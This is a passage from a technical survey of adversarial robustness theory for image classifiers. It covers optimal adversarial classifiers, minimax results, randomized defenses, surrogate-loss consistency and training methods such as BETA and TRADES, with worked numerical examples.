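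Feng and Paudice trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network, a residual network and a vision transformer on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from four classes. They used a squared-error loss and one-step attacks with budgets of 2/255 to 4/255. Under adversarial training, sharpness rose at first, then oscillated and drifted down, ending well below 2/η. The same pattern appeared with PGD, with Euclidean budgets and on photographs of house numbers. Random perturbations of the inputs didn't produce it in the convolutional network, so changing the training inputs at every step isn't enough to cause it.

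A two-parameter model suggests a reason. Its loss depends on the product xy, and is quadratic when the product is small and linear when it is large. Without an adversary, the loss is zero whenever x or y is zero, and from suitable starting points gradient descent ends at x = 0 with sharpness just below 2/η. If an adversary can shift x by up to c, it can move x away from zero, so only y = 0 gives zero loss. Feng and Paudice prove that training then ends with sharpness of order η + c². For η = 0.01 and c = 0.1, that is 0.02 up to a constant factor, compared with 2/η = 200.

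The networks had fewer than a million parameters, and the perturbation budgets were at most half the usual 8/255. The sharpness measurement also holds the adversarial inputs fixed, so it misses the kinks in the loss that appear when the worst input changes. In the network experiments, the adversarial loss began to oscillate around when sharpness began to fall, so low sharpness did not mean that the loss fell smoothly.

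## What would an exact solution of the adversarial problem look like?

No training method can do better than the best possible classifier. To find that classifier, suppose we know the data distribution, can use any function of the input as a classifier, and can minimise the adversarial error itself instead of a smooth loss.

Without an adversary, the solution is the Bayes classifier, which gives each input its more probable label. Its error, the Bayes error, is the lowest ordinary error any classifier can have. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, defines an adversarial Bayes classifier as one that minimises the adversarial error. It cannot be determined one input at a time, because the label at a point affects the error on every example that the adversary can move there. Most exact results are for two labels, +1 and −1, where choosing a classifier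 means choosing the region in which it outputs +1.

### Splitting the adversarial error

Take a single example. If the classifier already gets it wrong, the adversary can leave it alone, and it counts as an ordinary error and as an adversarial error. If the classifier gets it right, it counts as an adversarial error only if some point within ε receives a different label. Averaging over the data gives

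adversarial error = ordinary error + share of correctly classified examples within ε of the decision boundary.

A classifier's adversarial error is the share of examples it gets wrong plus the share it gets right that are within the adversary's reach of the boundary. If it gets 5% wrong and another 20% right but within reach, its adversarial error is 25%. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021) prove this identity for two labels and any measure of distance in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*.

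The two terms can pull in different directions. Suppose that the data cover a 10-by-10 square evenly, and that the true label is +1 inside a disc of radius 2 and −1 outside it. The adversary has a Euclidean budget of 0.4. Three candidate classifiers compare as follows:

| Region labelled +1 | Ordinary error | Correct but within reach | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc of radius 2 | 0% | 10.1% | 10.1% |
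| Disc of radius 1.6 | 4.5% | 3.5% | 8.0% |
| Nothing | 12.6% | 0% | 12.6% |

The first classifier is perfect on clean data, but the adversary can push examples across the circle from both sides. Shrinking the disc to 1.6 misclassifies the +1 examples between the two circles, but the adversary can no longer push any −1 example into the disc. Shrinking it further would lose more +1 examples without protecting any more −1 examples. The best radius is the true radius minus ε, and once ε reaches 1, keeping a disc is no better than labelling everything −1.

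### A penalty on boundary length

In this example, the adversarial error for any radius between 1.6 and 2.4 is exactly 2ε times the length of the boundary times the density of the data, so the smallest circle in that range has the lowest error.

A similar rule holds much more generally when ε is small. A strip of width ε along one side of a boundary of length L has an area of about εL. Let ρ₊ and ρ₋ be the densities of the two classes near the boundary, scaled so that they add up to the density of all the data. The correctly classified examples in the strip make up about ερ₊L of the data on the +1 side and about ερ₋L on the −1 side. These shares add up to ε(ρ₊ + ρ₋)L, so the adversarial error is roughly the ordinary error plus ε times the boundary length, weighted by data density. The disc has a factor of 2 because its labels are never mixed, so each side of the circle contributes the full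 density. In more than two dimensions, surface area replaces length.

A classifier can reduce this penalty by straightening its boundary or moving it to where data are sparse. It can also remove small islands of one label inside the other, as it does with the disc at a large budget. Under the max norm, the penalty also depends on the boundary's direction. The strip beside a boundary with unit normal n has width ε‖n‖₁, so a diagonal boundary in the plane incurs √2 times the penalty per unit length of a vertical one. The linear classifier in the two-feature example ignored one feature for the same reason.

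Bungert and colleagues call the second term of the identity, divided by ε, a nonlocal perimeter, because it depends on a strip and not only on the line. They prove that unions and intersections of best regions are also best regions, so there is a largest and a smallest one. With Euclidean distance, at least one best region has a boundary without corners, even if the ordinary Bayes classifier's boundary is jagged.

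The ordinary Bayes classifier need not be unique, since either label gives the same ordinary error wherever both are equally likely. *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (2022) shows that, under certain conditions, the adversarial solutions approach the Bayes classifier with the smallest weighted boundary as the budget shrinks to zero.

The adversarial total variation extends the perimeter to functions with values between 0 and 1. In *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation*, Bungert and Schmitt (2026) rewrite it as a maximum over random walks whose steps are at most ε long. This lets them describe its subgradients, which replace the gradient at kinks. Well-known image-denoising algorithms are based on a similar formula for ordinary total variation, and Bungert and Schmitt say the same ideas could apply to adversarial training.

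### The adversary's best attack

The same problem looks different from the adversary's side. Suppose the adversary has to move first, without seeing the classifier. It moves every example by at most ε, and someone who knows the resulting distribution then picks the best classifier for it. The adversary wants to make the Bayes error of the moved data as large as possible. Going first can't help the adversary, so the result is at most the lowest adversarial error. The minimax theorem for binary classification says that the two are equal:

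lowest adversarial error = largest Bayes error that the adversary can create by moving each example at most ε.

Pydi and Jog prove this for Euclidean space with any norm in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022), and show that a best classifier and a best attack both exist. In *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023), Frank and Niles-Weed prove a version that drops an assumption about densities from an earlier form of the theorem. The best classifier and the best attack form a saddle point, so adversarial classification with two labels is guaranteed to have one, provided the classifier can be any function and the objective is the error rate.

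If a +1 example and a −1 example lie at most 2ε apart, the adversary can move both to the midpoint, where any classifier gets one of them wrong. When the two labels are equally common, the value, which is the lowest adversarial error, is half the largest share of one class that the adversary can pair with the other in this way.

In a simple example, half the data is at −1 with label −1 and the other half is at +1 with label +1, so the two groups are 2 apart. With ε = 0.5, the adversary can move two examples to the same point only if they are at most 1 apart. The lowest adversarial error is therefore 0, and any boundary between −0.5 and 0.5 achieves it. With ε = 1, the adversary can move everything to 0, where the two labels are equally common, so the lowest adversarial error is 1/2. This assumes that the adversary may use the whole budget. Bungert and colleagues require changes strictly smaller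 than ε, so in their version the error is still 0 at ε = 1 and is 1/2 for any larger ε.

Pairing also proves that 1.6 is the best radius for the disc. The adversary can pair every +1 example farther than 1.2 from the centre with a −1 example at most 0.8 away. Those +1 examples make up 8.0% of the data, so no classifier of any shape can have an adversarial error below 8.0%.

For the two point masses, the differences between optimal classifiers matter more at ε = 1 than at ε = 0.5. At ε = 0.5, every boundary between two optimal boundaries is also optimal. At ε = 1, "always +1" and "always −1" are both optimal, but some classifiers in between are wrong on every example. Frank calls the solution unique up to degeneracy if every region between any two optimal regions is also optimal. The solution is unique in this sense exactly when some optimal attack leaves no data where the labels are equally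 likely.

For data on a line, we can find the best boundary by checking the effect of moving it slightly. Let the classifier output +1 to the right of a point a. Moving a to the right protects −1 examples at a − ε and exposes +1 examples at a + ε. At the best a, the density of −1 examples at a − ε therefore equals the density of +1 examples at a + ε. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) states that if the densities are smooth and cross at finitely many points with different slopes, then for small enough ε some best classifier satisfies conditions of this kind at all its boundary points.

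Suppose that 80% of examples have label −1 and follow a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1, and the other 20% have label +1 and mean +1, with the same variance. The condition gives

a = ln 4 / (2(1 − ε)),

which is 0.69 without an adversary and 1.39 at ε = 0.5. The best attack shifts both groups towards each other by ε, so at ε = 0.5 their means become −0.5 and +0.5. The Bayes error of the shifted data is 18.6%, the same as the adversarial error of the boundary at 1.39. Neither side can do better by changing its choice alone.

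### When does it help to randomise?

An earlier result seems to contradict this theorem. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proved that the game has no equilibrium if neither side randomises, and that for any fixed classifier, some random mixture does better. But their adversary incurs a small penalty, either for each example it moves or for how far it moves them. Pydi and Jog attribute the difference to this penalty.

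In the example with two normal distributions, the equilibrium requires the adversary to shift every example, including those too far from the boundary to change sides. An adversary penalised for each perturbation attacks only the examples near the boundary. It moves the nearby +1 examples to the −1 side and the nearby −1 examples to the +1 side. The strip just on the +1 side of the boundary then contains only −1 examples that crossed over. The classifier's best response is to relabel that strip, after which the original attack is no longer optimal. Pinot and colleagues consider it unrealistic for an adversary to perturb every input when it gains nothing by doing so. However, the usual definition of robust accuracy does not penalise perturbations within the budget, and the theorem of Pydi and Jog applies under that definition.

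Randomising can also help against the usual adversary if the available classifiers are limited. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with half the data at 0, labelled −1, and a quarter each at −1 and +1, labelled +1. The budget is 1. One classifier outputs +1 only to the left of −1/2, and the other only to the right of 1/2. Each has an adversarial error of 1, because the adversary can move every +1 example to 0 and every −1 example into the region labelled +1. If the defender tosses a fair coin to choose between them for each prediction, moving a −1 example left or right fails half the time. The +1 examples are still always misclassified, so the adversarial error falls to 3/4.

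Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, give an exact formula for this gain:

adversarial error of the mixture = average adversarial error of its members − average matching penny gap.

The gap at an example is the probability of drawing a member that some perturbation can fool, minus the highest probability that any single perturbation fools the drawn member. It is positive when different members need different perturbations. In the three-point example, the gap is 1/2 at the point 0 and zero elsewhere. Since half the data are at 0, the average gap is 1/4, which lowers the error from 1 to 3/4. In another of their examples, no linear classifier has an adversarial error below 1/3, but a mixture of two reaches 1/4.

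With two labels and no limits on the classifier, the advantage of randomising disappears. Let u(x) be the probability that a randomised classifier outputs +1 at x. The classifier can draw a number t uniformly between 0 and 1 and output +1 wherever u(x) is above t. Against a −1 example, the adversary's best move is to the point in the perturbation set where u is highest, because that point is misclassified for every t at which any point in the set is. The same holds for +1 examples and the lowest value of u. There is therefore no matching penny gap, and the randomised classifier's adversarial error is the average of the errors of the fixed classifiers that each use a single t. At least one of these fixed classifiers must do as well as that average.

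In the three-point example, any t below 1/2 labels both outer regions +1 and gives an adversarial error of 1, while any t above 1/2 labels everything −1 and gives an error of 1/2. The average is the mixture's error of 3/4, so always answering −1 is better than using the mixture. The same argument applies to a classifier that adds random noise to its input, although a limited model might not represent the improved classifier. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues show that mixing gives no advantage within a family of classifiers whose regions are closed under unions and intersections, a condition that linear classifiers don't meet.

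The argument fails with three labels, because a single threshold can't order them. For example, suppose three equally common labels sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 2, and the Euclidean budget is 1. The adversary can move an example to the midpoint of either adjacent side. A fixed classifier must give each midpoint one label, so it can protect at most one corner, and its adversarial error is at least 2/3. A randomised classifier can reduce the error to 1/2 by assigning each midpoint one of its two nearest labels with equal probability. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) uses graph theory to study such cases on discrete data.

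Meunier and colleagues prove that min-max equals max-min for any family of classifiers if both sides may randomise and the loss is bounded and meets a mild continuity condition. A best attack always exists, but the defender may have no best mixture of classifiers, only mixtures whose loss is arbitrarily close to the optimum.

All these results measure the average error on a single attempt by an attacker who can't predict the coin toss. In the triangle, an attacker who can try the same midpoint ten times, with a new toss each time, has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once.

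Pinot and colleagues built a mixture of two CIFAR-10 networks, one adversarially trained and the other trained on adversarial inputs crafted against the first, and used the second for 20% of predictions. They reported 55% robust accuracy under a PGD attack adapted to the mixture, compared with 42% for the first network alone. But Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, note that later work found existing methods for building such mixtures more vulnerable than claimed. Some of the 13-point gain may therefore be due to a weak attack.

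### Why taking turns can fail

Even when an equilibrium exists, the two sides may not reach it by taking turns. In the three-point example, suppose that the defender can use only the two one-sided classifiers and starts with the left one. The adversary moves the −1 examples to the left. The defender switches to the right classifier, which cuts the error on those inputs from 1 to 1/2. The adversary then moves the examples to the right, the defender switches back, and the cycle repeats forever. Each switch lowers the error on the latest attack, but the adversarial error stays at 1. The equilibrium for these two classifiers is the even mixture, which no single step reaches.

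Cycles can occur even if the set of classifiers includes an excellent fixed solution. In the feature model of Tsipras and colleagues, one strong feature is right 95% of the time, and the means of many weak features lean towards the correct label by 0.04, half the adversary's budget. If the classifier starts by relying on the weak features, the adversary moves their means to 0.04 on the wrong side. The classifier's best reply is to reverse its weights on those features, which then predict the label almost perfectly on the new data. The adversary then moves the means to 0.12 on the correct side, and the classifier reverses its weights again. Its robust accuracy is close to zero in every round.

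The best classifier ignores the weak features and has an adversarial error of 5%. By the minimax theorem, no classifier can do better, because the adversary can turn each weak feature into noise by shifting it by 0.04. This is the best attack, and it uses only half the budget. But when the classifier ignores the weak features, the adversary has no reason to prefer this shift to any other.

Ordinary adversarial training takes only one small step against each attack, and this kept the weight on a weak feature near zero in the linear examples. The cycles show the risk of fully training a new model on the last model's adversarial inputs, but they don't show that PGD training itself must cycle.

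### Must robustness cost accuracy?

In the feature model, any classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.08. The proof compares attacked +1 examples with clean −1 examples. After the adversary shifts the weak features of a +1 example by 0.08, they follow the same distribution as those of a clean −1 example. The two groups then differ only in the strong feature, which is positive for 95% of the attacked +1 examples and 5% of the clean −1 examples, so no input is more than 19 times as likely in the first group as in the second. A classifier that mislabels 1% of clean −1 examples can therefore correctly label at most 19% of the attacked +1 examples. The same argument works with the labels swapped.

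With a smaller budget, the conflict almost disappears. If the adversary can shift each feature by only 0.02, the weak features still have a mean of 0.02 on the correct side. Their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so a classifier that uses only them has 97.7% robust accuracy and more than 99.9% clean accuracy, both higher than with the strong feature alone.

The two normal distributions show a gradual version of the conflict:

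| Budget | Best boundary | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy with the boundary at 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 88.8% | 88.8% | 88.8% |
| 0.5 | 1.39 | 86.3% | 81.4% | 79.2% |
| 0.8 | 3.47 | 80.1% | 80.0% | 71.3% |

As the budget grows, the best classifier predicts the rarer label less often, and at 0.8 it almost always predicts −1. If both labels are equally common, the best boundary is at 0 for every budget below 1, so the same classifier is best on clean and attacked inputs. An adversary still lowers the best achievable accuracy, but optimising for robustness doesn't reduce clean accuracy.

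Some of the conflict comes from the standard definition of adversarial error, which keeps an example's original label wherever the adversary moves it. In the disc example, the adversary can move a +1 example from just inside the circle to a point where the true label is −1. The perfect classifier then outputs −1, which is correct at the new point but counts as an error. Pydi and Jog list alternative definitions that wouldn't count it as one. The standard definition makes sense only if the adversary's budget is too small to change the true label, which is not the case in the disc example.

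Pydi and Jog note that, under the standard definition, zero adversarial error requires the two classes to be at least 2ε apart. If they are, perfect clean accuracy and perfect robust accuracy do not conflict. For the usual CIFAR-10 budget, this would mean that pictures of different classes always differ by more than 16/255 in at least one pixel value. Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues checked 500 training images and found few close neighbours, which is encouraging but weak evidence about all the images the distribution could produce. If the classes are that far apart, the loss of clean accuracy in adversarially trained networks must come from the limits of the model, the training method or the finite data, and not from the exact solution.

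## Does lowering the adversarial loss lower the adversarial error?

The adversarial error counts mistakes, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and training lowers a surrogate such as cross-entropy instead. A low enough adversarial loss guarantees a low adversarial error, but above that level the loss can fall while the error rises. Suppose a two-label model has a worst-case loss of 0.6 on each of ten examples. Even in the worst case, it gives the correct label a probability of about 55%, so no allowed change can fool it. A second model has a worst-case loss of 0.1 on nine examples and 3 on the tenth. Its average loss is lower, at 0.39, but an adversary can fool it on one example in ten.

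Ordinary training has the same weakness. Adversarial training adds another, because the attack also relies on the surrogate to choose its inputs.

### The highest loss may not be a mistake

Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2024) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that an attacker who maximises cross-entropy can miss a successful attack. Suppose there are ten classes, the first is correct, and the attacker can reach two points. The model's probabilities are (0.11, 0.09, 0.1, …, 0.1) at the first point and (0.49, 0.51, 0, …, 0) at the second. The model classifies the first point correctly, with a loss of −ln 0.11 = 2.21, and misclassifies the second, with a loss of −ln 0.49 = 0.71. The attacker picks the first point because its loss is higher, and so misses the point that causes an error.

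Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct label, while a mistake depends on whether some other label has a higher probability. If the model is wrong, the correct label has a probability of at most 1/2, so the loss is at least ln 2, or 0.69. If the model is right and there are K classes, the correct label has a probability of at least 1/K, so the loss is at most ln K, which is 2.30 for ten classes. With ten classes, a prediction with a loss between 0.69 and 2.30 can therefore be right or wrong. With two classes, the two limits are equal and the point with the highest loss is always the point with the lowest margin, so this problem arises only with three or more classes.

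Maximising the loss can fail to find a misclassification even in a linear model where the attacker finds the exact maximum. Robey and colleagues give an example with three classes, whose scores at the input (x₁, x₂) are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. At (0, −1) the scores are (1, 0, 0), and the first class is correct. With a Euclidean budget of 0.8, the highest cross-entropy is at (0, −0.2), where the scores are (0.2, 0, 0), the loss is 0.97 and the prediction is still correct. Moving diagonally to (0.57, −0.43) gives scores of (0.43, −0.57, 0.57), so the model wrongly predicts the third class, but the loss is only 0.92. Cross-entropy is highest here when both wrong classes score close to the right one, although a mistake requires only one of them to overtake it.

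### What a low loss still guarantees

Robey and colleagues conclude that using a surrogate in the min-max objective "voids all guarantees" of robustness. This is too strong. If any allowed change fools the model, the loss at that point is at least ln 2, so the highest loss in the perturbation set is at least ln 2 as well. Averaging over examples gives

adversarial error ≤ adversarial loss / ln 2.

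Frank proves this inequality for two labels and a general surrogate, with the loss at a margin of zero in place of ln 2. The argument works for cross-entropy with any number of classes. For example, an adversarial loss of 0.05 guarantees an adversarial error of at most 7.2%. The guarantee still holds when the attacker chooses poorly in the ten-class example, because the harmless point has a loss of 2.21, far above ln 2. The average loss therefore still reflects that the example may be vulnerable.

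The guarantee is useless once the adversarial loss reaches 0.69, because the bound on the error is then 100%. Below that, the bound is usually loose, because it equals the error only if the worst-case loss is exactly ln 2 on every vulnerable example and zero on every other example. The most robust CIFAR-10 network that Robey and colleagues tested has an adversarial error of at least 29.3%, so by the same bound its adversarial loss must be at least 0.20.

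The guarantee also holds only for the true maximum of the loss. An attack may find a lower loss, as FGSM does after catastrophic overfitting, and dividing that loss by ln 2 is not guaranteed to bound the adversarial error. Finally, a low loss on the training examples bounds the error only on those examples.

### An attacker who looks for mistakes

Robey and colleagues propose giving the attacker a different objective from the defender. For each wrong label j, their attack searches the perturbation set for the point with the highest value of

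score of label j − score of the correct label.

It then keeps the point with the highest value over all the wrong labels. If that value is positive, the model misclassifies the point. If it is negative, no wrong label scores higher than the correct one anywhere in the set, so no adversarial example exists. In the three-class example, aiming at the third class raises the difference from −1 to 0.13 and finds the mistake that cross-entropy missed. The attack is called BETA, for Best Targeted Attack. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) had already used an attack with several targets to test models, but not to train them.

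In BETA training, the defender minimises the cross-entropy at the point the attack returns. The game is then non-zero-sum, because the attacker's gain is no longer the defender's loss. If the search is exact, this cross-entropy divided by ln 2 also bounds the adversarial error, since every misclassified point has a loss of at least ln 2. The bound is at least as tight as the usual one, which uses the highest loss in the perturbation set. In the three-class example, the loss in the bound is 0.92 instead of 0.97. But for a neural network, each of BETA's searches uses gradients and can miss the maximum, as PGD can.

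The attack runs a separate search for each wrong label. With ten classes and ten steps, it needs 91 gradient computations per batch, compared with 11 for PGD training. Robey and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and tested it under five attacks. The table gives the lowest accuracy across the five attacks, both for the checkpoint that did best on held-out images and for the last checkpoint. TRADES and MART are two other training methods. TRADES penalises changes in the network's predictions, and MART puts extra weight on misclassified examples.

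| Training method | Clean accuracy, best / last | Robust accuracy, best / last |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7% / 83.2% | 43.6% / 39.5% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.6% / 81.4% | 43.3% / 41.0% |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.8% / 77.2% | 44.8% / 41.1% |
| BETA, 5 steps | 87.0% / 86.7% | 41.4% / 41.0% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4% / 85.3% | 44.3% / 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1% / 81.7% | 45.3% / 45.3% |

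With ten steps and the best checkpoints, BETA gains 0.7 points of robust accuracy and 1.7 points of clean accuracy over PGD. With the last checkpoints, the robust gain is 4.7 points, because BETA avoids most of the late decline known as robust overfitting. Robey and colleagues attribute that decline to the mismatch between cross-entropy and the classification error. The table doesn't isolate this cause, since BETA also uses about eight times as much computation per batch.

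BETA works well as a test of finished models. On nine of the most robust published CIFAR-10 networks, 30 steps of BETA from a single start gave accuracies within 0.17 points of AutoAttack's and took about a fifth of the time. For the most robust network, BETA gave 70.78% and AutoAttack 70.69%. However, an existing targeted attack, APGD-T, matched or slightly beat BETA on all nine networks with the same number of steps. The advantage seems to come from aiming at each wrong label in turn rather than from anything specific to BETA.

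### Reflecting the loss

With two classes, the logistic loss and the margin agree on the worst point, but a gradient search may find it more easily using one than the other. Mianjy and Arora (2023), in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, let the defender minimise the usual logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−z)), where z is the margin. Their attacker maximises the reflected loss

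−ln(1 + exp(z)).

The logistic loss and the reflected loss both rise as the margin falls, so they have the same maximiser. But at a margin of 5, the slope of the logistic loss has magnitude 0.007, while that of the reflected loss has magnitude 0.993. An attack that follows the logistic loss therefore barely moves an input that the network classifies confidently, and attacks usually have to start from such inputs. The reflected loss flattens only after the attack has succeeded.

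Mianjy and Arora justify the change by arguing that an attacker should maximise a lower bound on the classification error, whereas the logistic loss is (after rescaling) an upper bound. Robey and colleagues reason the same way. But the reflected loss is always negative and the error is never below zero, so the lower bound is trivial. The benefit comes from the reflected loss's slope and from its concavity in the margin, which Mianjy and Arora need for their proofs.

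Their experiments on handwritten 0s and 1s fit this explanation. An ordinarily trained network had an error of 0.3% under a Euclidean PGD attack on the logistic loss and 25.6% under the same attack on the reflected loss. Reflecting the loss made no difference for FGSM and its multi-step version, which use only the signs of the slopes. Training with the reflected Euclidean attack cut the error under that attack from 3.4% to 0.8%.

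They also proved a convergence theorem for networks with one hidden layer and leaky ReLU activations, which have a small slope for negative inputs. It assumes that a linear classifier separates the data with a margin γ larger than the Euclidean budget ε. The number of training steps needed to reduce the error to order τ grows as 1/((γ − ε)²τ²). The theorem holds for any width, covers new inputs, and includes the convergence of the PGD attack, which the theorems on very wide networks left out. But it counts an example as an error only if some attack makes the network wrong by more than a fixed amount. An attack that can barely flip the prediction may take arbitrarily long to find.

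With more than two classes, the best wrong label for the attacker to favour isn't obvious. Mianjy and Arora choose the most likely one, but give an example where this fails. The scores are 2x₁, x₁ and 10x₂, the input is (1, 0), and the Euclidean budget is 0.3. The second class is the most likely wrong answer, but it can't overtake the first within this budget. The third scores 0 at the input but wins at (1, 0.3), where it scores 3 and the first scores 2. BETA would find this attack because it tries every class. On CIFAR-10, training with the reflected loss made no significant difference. Robust accuracy against 16-step attacks at 8/255 was 48.8%, compared with 48.9% for ordinary PGD training.

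### Does the best loss lead to the best error?

The ln 2 bound is useful only when the adversarial loss can get close to zero. With noisy labels or a large perturbation budget, even the best classifier may have a high adversarial loss. Training could still succeed if every classifier with near-minimal adversarial loss also had near-minimal adversarial error.

A surrogate loss is adversarially consistent for a data distribution if, for every sequence of classifiers whose adversarial loss tends to its lowest possible value, the adversarial error also tends to its lowest possible value. Without an adversary, a convex function of the margin needs only a negative slope at zero to be consistent for every distribution. Many convex losses meet this condition, including the logistic loss.

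Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, proved that no convex loss of this kind is consistent for every distribution when there is an adversary. In a simple counterexample described by Frank, the two labels are equally common and the inputs for each label are spread evenly over the same ball of radius ε, so the input carries no information about the label. The defender does best by giving the same answer everywhere, which has an adversarial error of 1/2.

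A classifier could score every input 1/n except the centre of the ball, which it scores −1/n. Every input is within ε of the centre, so the adversary can move every +1 example there and make the classifier wrong. The classifier already gets the −1 examples wrong, except any at the centre, which the adversary can move away. The adversarial error is therefore 1, twice its minimum. But the worst-case margin is only −1/n, so the adversarial logistic loss is ln(1 + exp(1/n)). This is 0.744 for n = 10 and 0.698 for n = 100, and it tends to its minimum, ln 2, as n grows, even though the error stays at 1.

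This doesn't contradict the earlier guarantee. The loss never falls below ln 2, so the bound on the error never falls below 100%.

The trouble comes from indecision. When both labels are equally likely, a convex loss φ has its lowest average at a score of zero, because

½φ(α) + ½φ(−α) ≥ φ(0)

for every score α. Near zero, a tiny change in the score flips the prediction at almost no cost. Without an adversary, a flip is harmless where the labels are tied, since either answer has the same error. With an adversary, having both answers available within reach lets it defeat both labels.

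Some non-convex losses avoid this by penalising a score of zero more heavily than a large score of either sign when the two labels are equally likely. For example, the shifted sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + exp(α − τ)) with τ = 1, is 0.73 at a score of zero but averages about 0.5 at a large score of either sign. Meunier and colleagues showed that such losses satisfy a weaker condition called calibration, which considers one original input at a time, but they couldn't prove consistency. Frank and Niles-Weed settled the question in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*. They showed that, under mild conditions, a loss is adversarially consistent for every distribution exactly when some score α makes the left side of the inequality above smaller than φ(0).

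The unshifted sigmoid fails this test because its two terms always add up to 1. Consistent losses also have the practical drawback of levelling off for badly misclassified points. At a score of −10, the slope of the shifted sigmoid with τ = 1 has a magnitude of about 0.00002, compared with nearly 1 for the logistic loss, so gradient descent on the shifted sigmoid would learn almost nothing from such a point.

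### Ties and restricted models

Published statements on this question conflict, partly because researchers treat a score of exactly zero differently. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, first showed that no convex loss is calibrated for linear models. They counted a score of zero as wrong for both labels. Meunier and colleagues object that convex losses fail under this rule even without an adversary, because on a single input whose two labels are equally likely, a score of zero minimises the loss but always counts as wrong. The ball example avoids the dispute because none of its scores is zero.

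Real models also can't represent every function, whereas the positive result of Frank and Niles-Weed allows the classifier to be any function. In *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) studied restricted sets, such as linear models and networks with one hidden layer. They found that calibration doesn't imply consistency for these sets, and that no continuous surrogate is consistent without assumptions about the data. In *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, Zhong (2025) showed that for most sets of models in practical use, the usual adversarial version of a convex loss has no useful distribution-free bound on the excess error. Zhong proposed smooth alternatives that do have such bounds and reported higher clean and robust accuracy than TRADES.

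### When cross-entropy is good enough

A loss that is not adversarially consistent for some distributions can still be consistent for others. Frank's *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) shows that, for data with a probability density, a convex loss that is consistent without an adversary is also adversarially consistent if and only if the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy. This means that some optimal attack must leave no data for which both labels are equally likely.

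The ball fails this condition because both labels are equally likely at every point. Frank calls the example atypical, but a large attack budget can create the same situation in ordinary-looking data. One example is the previous section's two normal distributions, with means −1 and +1, when the labels are equally common. For any ε below 1, the best attack leaves the means apart and the logistic loss is consistent. At ε = 1, the attack makes the two distributions coincide, so both labels are equally likely at every input. A classifier whose score alternates between 1/n and −1/n over distances shorter than ε then has an adversarial error of 1, even though its adversarial loss is close to the minimum of ln 2 for large n.

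In the most favourable case, some classifier has zero adversarial error, as happens when the two classes are more than 2ε apart. The lowest adversarial loss is then also zero, so the ln 2 bound gives a rate with no further conditions on the data, and halving the loss halves the bound. Meunier and colleagues had already proved consistency in this case, but without a rate.

Frank's 2025 results also cover data where some error is unavoidable. Let the excess error and excess loss be the amounts by which a classifier exceeds the lowest possible adversarial error and loss. Suppose that, under some attack that is optimal for the surrogate, the probability of the label +1 is always at least a away from 1/2. For the logistic loss,

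excess error ≤ 2.62 × excess loss / (ln 2 − h(½ − a)),

where h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the lowest average logistic loss on an input whose label is +1 with probability p. The closer the labels are to a tie, the weaker the bound becomes:

| Distance a from a tie | Excess error is at most |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.8 × excess loss |
| 0.25 | 20 × excess loss |
| 0.1 | 130 × excess loss |

Frank gives an example with a = 0.25. The inputs lie in two intervals separated by a gap of at least 2ε, and the label is +1 with probability 1/4 in the left interval and 3/4 in the right. The adversary gains nothing by moving the inputs, so the label probabilities stay 0.25 away from 1/2. An excess loss of 0.01 then guarantees an excess error of at most 20 percentage points.

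For losses that penalise indecision, a similar bound holds with a = 0 and no assumption about the data. With the shifted sigmoid at τ = 1, the factor is about 11.

Many distributions have inputs arbitrarily close to a tie, including the normal distributions above at ε < 1. Frank also proves a bound for these, as long as the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique, but it is extremely weak. For two normal distributions with variance 1, means 1.4 apart and a budget of 0.2, the bound based on Frank's estimate of how much data lies near a tie drops below 100% only when the excess logistic loss is less than about 7 × 10⁻⁹. The result therefore establishes that the error converges but doesn't give a useful rate. Frank leaves open whether the bounds can be improved, and says that one of the constants looks like an artefact of the proof.

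### TRADES

Another approach changes the defender's objective. TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, starts from the split of the adversarial error into ordinary errors and correctly classified examples within reach of the boundary. It uses a separate surrogate for each part. With two labels and a score f(x), training minimises the average of

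φ(y f(x)) + max over x′ of φ(f(x) f(x′)/λ),

where x′ ranges over the perturbation set. The first term is the clean loss. The second is large when some allowed change gives the score a different sign, so it pushes the boundary away from the data. A smaller λ gives more weight to this stability.

The attacker in TRADES doesn't use the label, but searches for the point where the model's output differs most from its output on the original input. When the model gets an input wrong, ordinary adversarial training pushes its predictions across the whole perturbation set towards the right answer. The second term of TRADES instead pushes predictions on nearby points towards the same wrong answer, so only the clean loss corrects the mistake. However, because the second term doesn't need labels, it can also be computed on unlabelled data.

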